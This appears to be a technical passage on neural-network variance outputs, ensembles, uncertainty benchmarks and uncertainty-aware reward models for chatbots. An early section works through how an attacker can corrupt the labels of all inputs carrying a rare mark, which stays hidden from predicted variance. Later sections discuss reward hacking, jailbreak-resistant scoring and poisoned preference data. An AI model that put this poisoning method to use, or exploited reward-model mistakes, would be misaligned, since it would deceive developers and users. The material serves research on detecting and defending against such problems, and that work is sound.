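If one grader marks every essay 2 points too high, the predicted mean is 2 points too high and the predicted variance does not change, as with the depth camera that always reads 15 millimetres off. If that grader marks a random half of the essays and an accurate colleague marks the rest, the mean is 1 point too high and the variance rises by 1. But if the graders split the essays by subject and the generous one marks all the history essays, the network learns to predict history scores 2 points too high, and the variance again stays the same.

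This matters most when somebody corrupts labels on purpose. Take labels with a noise variance of 1, and an attacker who adds 10 to some share of them within a group of similar inputs:

| Share of labels corrupted | Error in the predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 26 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| All | 10 | 1 |

The variance is largest when good and bad labels are evenly mixed, and it's the same at 90% corruption as at 10%. An attacker who controls 5% of a data set therefore does better to corrupt the labels of every input that carries some rare mark than to corrupt labels at random. Random corruption shifts the mean by 0.5 everywhere and raises the variance to 5.75, which someone might notice. Corrupting every marked input shifts the mean by the full 10 on those inputs and leaves the variance at 1. Loss attenuation gives no protection,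 because the weight $1/v$ is the same for the marked inputs as for clean ones.

A high predicted variance can help a reviewer find inputs with a mixture of good and bad labels, but a low one is no evidence that the labels are right. Finding labels that are consistently wrong requires labels from another source.

### Deep ensembles

Training several networks is the usual way to supplement a variance output. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Building one means training perhaps five or ten networks with variance outputs, each from different random starting weights and usually on the same data, then averaging their predicted means. The ensemble's total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. Kendall and Gal used the same sum for Monte Carlo dropout, with random runs through one network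 instead of separately trained networks.

Suppose five depth networks, all trained on offices, predict the distance to a wall 5 metres away. Their predictions are 4,990, 4,995, 5,000, 5,005 and 5,010 millimetres, each with a standard deviation of 36. The means have a variance of only 50, so the combined standard deviation is 36.7, hardly more than that of one network. For a staircase, they predict 2,700, 3,200, 3,600, 4,100 and 4,400 millimetres, each again with a standard deviation of 36, but the combined standard deviation is 611. Each network's small standard deviation makes its staircase prediction look precise, and only comparing the networks shows that the predictions are unreliable.

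Networks in an ensemble disagree on unfamiliar inputs because the training data do not constrain them there. Abbas and colleagues found that when the networks were large enough to fit the target curve, the ensemble's spread was small inside the training range and large outside it. When the networks were too small, they agreed on wrong predictions inside the training range.

The five networks also agree when the labels are biased. If every training label is 2 points too high, all five learn to predict 2 points too high, so neither the average variance nor the disagreement between them reflects the bias.

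### Tests with known noise

To check a predicted variance against the true variance, researchers have to add the noise themselves. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) did this in *DeepUQ* for points on a straight line and for simulated images of galaxies whose label is the sum of the pixel values. They added normal noise to either the labels or the inputs, at three levels equivalent to standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in the label. In each of the 12 resulting experiments, they compared an ensemble of ten networks, trained with β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$, with deep evidential regression, in which a single network outputs four numbers describing a distribution over the mean and the variance.

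The predicted noise rose with the true noise in every case, but its size was less reliable. Nevin and colleagues counted a method as calibrated if the true noise lay within one standard deviation of the mean of its predictions over the test set. By this criterion, the ensembles were calibrated in seven of the 12 experiments and the evidential networks in two. A method with more variable predictions meets the criterion more easily, so the counts are only a rough guide.

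On the straight-line data, the ensembles slightly overestimated the lowest noise level, as misfit would produce. If the predicted mean is typically off by 0.005, a true standard deviation of 0.01 is estimated as 0.0112, 12% too high. The same error raises the estimate of a standard deviation of 0.1 by only about 0.1%. The evidential networks also mostly overestimated low noise, but they underestimated medium and high noise.

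Both methods did worst on images with noisy pixels, where the benchmark's "true" uncertainty is debatable. Nevin and colleagues calculate it by error propagation, which gives the sum of 1,024 pixels with independent noise a standard deviation 32 times that of one pixel. But a network that has learned what galaxies look like can estimate the total better than by adding up the pixels, so its correct predicted variance would be lower than the benchmark's.

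All of this noise was Gaussian and had the same size for every input. These are the easiest conditions for a Gaussian loss, so five failures in 12 are reason for caution with harder data. Nevin and colleagues caution against applying the results to real data sets and suggest more research on calibrating these methods after training.

### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The two numbers an ensemble gives may not measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this for classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a classifier that predicts the noise on its logits, and evaluated them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

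For classification, the usual decomposition uses entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the aleatoric part. Suppose one network gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a wolf rather than a dog, and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 counts as epistemic. If both networks say 50%, all 0.693 is aleatoric.

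In practice the two parts were strongly correlated. On ImageNet their rank correlation was 0.78 to 0.99 for all 12 methods that allow the decomposition, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer examples of the ambiguous kinds of image, so uncertainty from limited training data is also highest for those images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less.

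They also compared the estimates with how much human annotators disagreed when labelling the same images. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all the methods. Nobody knows the highest achievable correlation, which is below 1 because many images tie in the ranking, but the estimates evidently capture only part of what makes people disagree.

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Unlike the other methods' estimates, this distance was essentially unrelated to annotator disagreement, and its correlation with an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty was only 0.15. Using the two together is a promising way to measure disagreement and unfamiliarity separately. However, the Mahalanobis method had been tuned on the same kind of image corruption that the test used, and its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images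 vanished when the corruption was one level stronger.

These figures are for classifiers, so they do not carry over directly to a regression network with a variance output. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026) raise the same doubt about such networks in *Gaussian Neural Networks*. They treat the uncertainty of a prediction as its expected error. Training a variance output means fitting a normal distribution to that error by maximum likelihood, and the error comes from both noise and the model's ignorance. They conclude that the common description of variance outputs as purely aleatoric is questionable.

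The argument holds wherever the network has training data and has not overfitted them, because it restates the fact that the output learns the average squared residual. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß also argue that an input far from the training data is unusual and so should get a high predicted variance. That is much less certain, since the training loss includes no such inputs. The evidence is mixed. When Kendall and Gal moved a depth network from outdoor to indoor scenes, its predicted noise fell slightly. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied a language model that scores chatbot answers, and found that its predicted variance was much larger on arithmetic problems, which they used as unfamiliar material. A variance output may rise on unfamiliar inputs, but only ensembles and similar methods are designed to do so.

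### When absorbing misfit helps

Abbas and colleagues consider it useful that the predicted variance absorbs misfit. They study model-based planning, in which a program learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses these predictions to improve its behaviour. Inaccurate predictions can mislead the program, so it should avoid relying on them, whether the errors come from noise or from a network that is too small.

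Their planner simulates up to $H$ steps ahead. For each number of steps $h$, it adds up the predicted variances along the way to get $\sigma^2_{1:h}$, and weights the resulting estimate by

$$w_h=\frac{\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:i}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight falls. With $\tau=0.1$ and accumulated variances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 after one, two and three steps, the weights are 61%, 37% and 2%, so the third step hardly counts.

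In tests on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar, planning without the variance-based weights severely damaged learning when the model had only 4 or 16 hidden units. With the weights, the program reached the same final performance as one that did not plan, and needed less experience to do so. Training the model with the Gaussian loss but planning without the weights did not help, so the benefit came from using the variances. Weights based on ensemble disagreement worked about as well early on, but performance collapsed later, presumably because the networks had converged on similar wrong predictions.

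In an ensemble of 20 networks with variance outputs, the sum of the two variances consistently correlated more strongly with the true squared error during training than either variance did alone.

The evidence comes from data without noise, where the variance output can only learn the model's errors. Other decisions do require separate estimates of noise and model error. *CAAL* addresses one of these, choosing which samples to send for expensive measurement. Measuring samples with high total variance wastes money if that variance is mostly noise. *CAAL* therefore ranks samples by the disagreement within an ensemble and discounts this where the predicted noise is high. On simulated particle data, it reports a 9.6% improvement in $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model explains, with 45.6% fewer labels.

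### Reward models: predicting noise in human preferences

Variance outputs are also used in training chatbots, where the labels are human judgements and mistakes can affect safety. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the chatbot can learn to exploit the mistake, a problem called reward hacking.

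The standard reward model gives each answer one number $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ to $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when many people's choices are pooled, this model ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, not by their average value. Suppose that information about a grant for poor students is worth −1 to the 80% of users who don't need it and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2, but it loses four out of five comparisons with an answer worth 0 to everyone. The variance of its value across users is about 19, which a single score cannot represent.

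In their alternative, distributional preference learning, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every answer. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, so the loss when people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

If the network wrongly puts $\mu_a$ below $\mu_b$ by 2 and the denominator is 1, the loss is 3.78, and doubling the denominator reduces it to 1.84. If the network is right by the same margin, doubling the denominator raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.17. The variance therefore grows where people's choices keep contradicting the predicted order, just as it grows in regression where residuals are large.

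Unlike in regression, the data do not determine the scale of $\sigma$, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The value of $\sigma$ is therefore meaningful only relative to the gaps between the means.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which instruction applied. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answer itself explains. With the normal distribution, this was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for both together, so the predicted variance reflected the two different standards behind the labels. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores and assumes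 no particular shape, gave 63%, 53% and 41%. The order is the same, but on the helpfulness data the share left to hidden factors rises from 11% to 37%, so the measured amount of "noise" depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

They then used the variance as a safeguard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A cautious reward model scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, which for a normal distribution is $\mu-2.33\,\sigma$. A harmful answer that some raters would like and others would reject has a high variance, so it ranks lower. The table shows how often each model ranked the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

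| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, judged by the 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| No assumed shape, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| No assumed shape, judged by the 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The flexible distribution cut the rate by more than half, compared with a third for the normal distribution. This is the closest this line of work has come to testing the Gaussian form, which did worse. A plausible reason is that answers which please one group of raters and appal another have two separate clusters of scores. A normal distribution matches the spread of these scores but not the low cluster, on which the 1% point depends. The comparison doesn't show how the scores are distributed, and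 choices between pairs are unlikely to reveal that.

Much of the disagreement that a reward model picks up comes from differences in taste rather than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In hand-checked samples of these disagreements, the length of an answer played a role in 38% and 44% of cases, and outright errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. The paper's reward models that predict a distribution were better than standard ones at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones. But a variance that comes largely from differences in taste is a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and a chatbot trained to avoid it will avoid answers that many people want.

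Lou and colleagues use the Gaussian loss in its original regression form. Their labels are ratings on a five-point scale for several qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, and the network predicts a mean and a variance for each. A normal distribution is clearly the wrong shape for these ratings, because a prediction half a point below the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8, puts 27% of its probability above the top. The paper does not compare it with another distribution, but it does compare the Gaussian loss with training a network that has no variance output. On a standard test of reward models, the Gaussian loss scored slightly lower, 91.7 against 92.0, and 87.6 against 88.3 with a different starting model.

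A third loss did best, with 92.9 and 89.9. It draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating $R$. On average this equals $(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2$, the improper criterion that Gneiting and Raftery warned about, which is always lowest at $\sigma=0$. Training with this loss can improve the predicted mean, but the predicted variance learns nothing about the noise. Lou and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian loss wherever they needed the uncertainty. They then trained a chatbot with a penalty on answers that had a high predicted variance. Without the penalty, the trained chatbot won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting version, and with it the chatbot won more at all three penalty thresholds they tried.

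In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with a mean and a variance output on preference data in which they had deliberately reversed a share of the choices. The model's uncertainty grew as that share rose toward one half. Past one half it shrank again, and the model became increasingly confident in the reversed preference. The corrupted-label table shows the same pattern. Sun and colleagues consider this behavior correct because the model describes the data it was given. However, someone worried about poisoned data cannot use the uncertainty to tell a mostly honest data set from a mostly corrupted one.

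They did not measure uncertainty by $\sigma$ itself, since a large variance need not mean much if the means are far apart. They used the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers. For two answers with the same $\sigma$, the overlap is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}\right),$$

which stays the same when all the scores and standard deviations change by a common factor. As a penalty in chatbot training, the overlap worked better than $\sigma$. The best chatbot trained this way won 54.7% of comparisons with reference answers from GPT-4o, compared with 49.1% for a standard reward model, with another language model as the judge. The result supports the overlap as a penalty, but Sun and colleagues assumed normal scores throughout and tried no other shape.

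*RewardUQ* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, does not fill that gap. It lists reward models that output a mean and a variance as one of four families of methods, but it studies epistemic uncertainty and tests only ensembles and Bayesian methods. For those methods, model size and the choice of starting weights mattered most.
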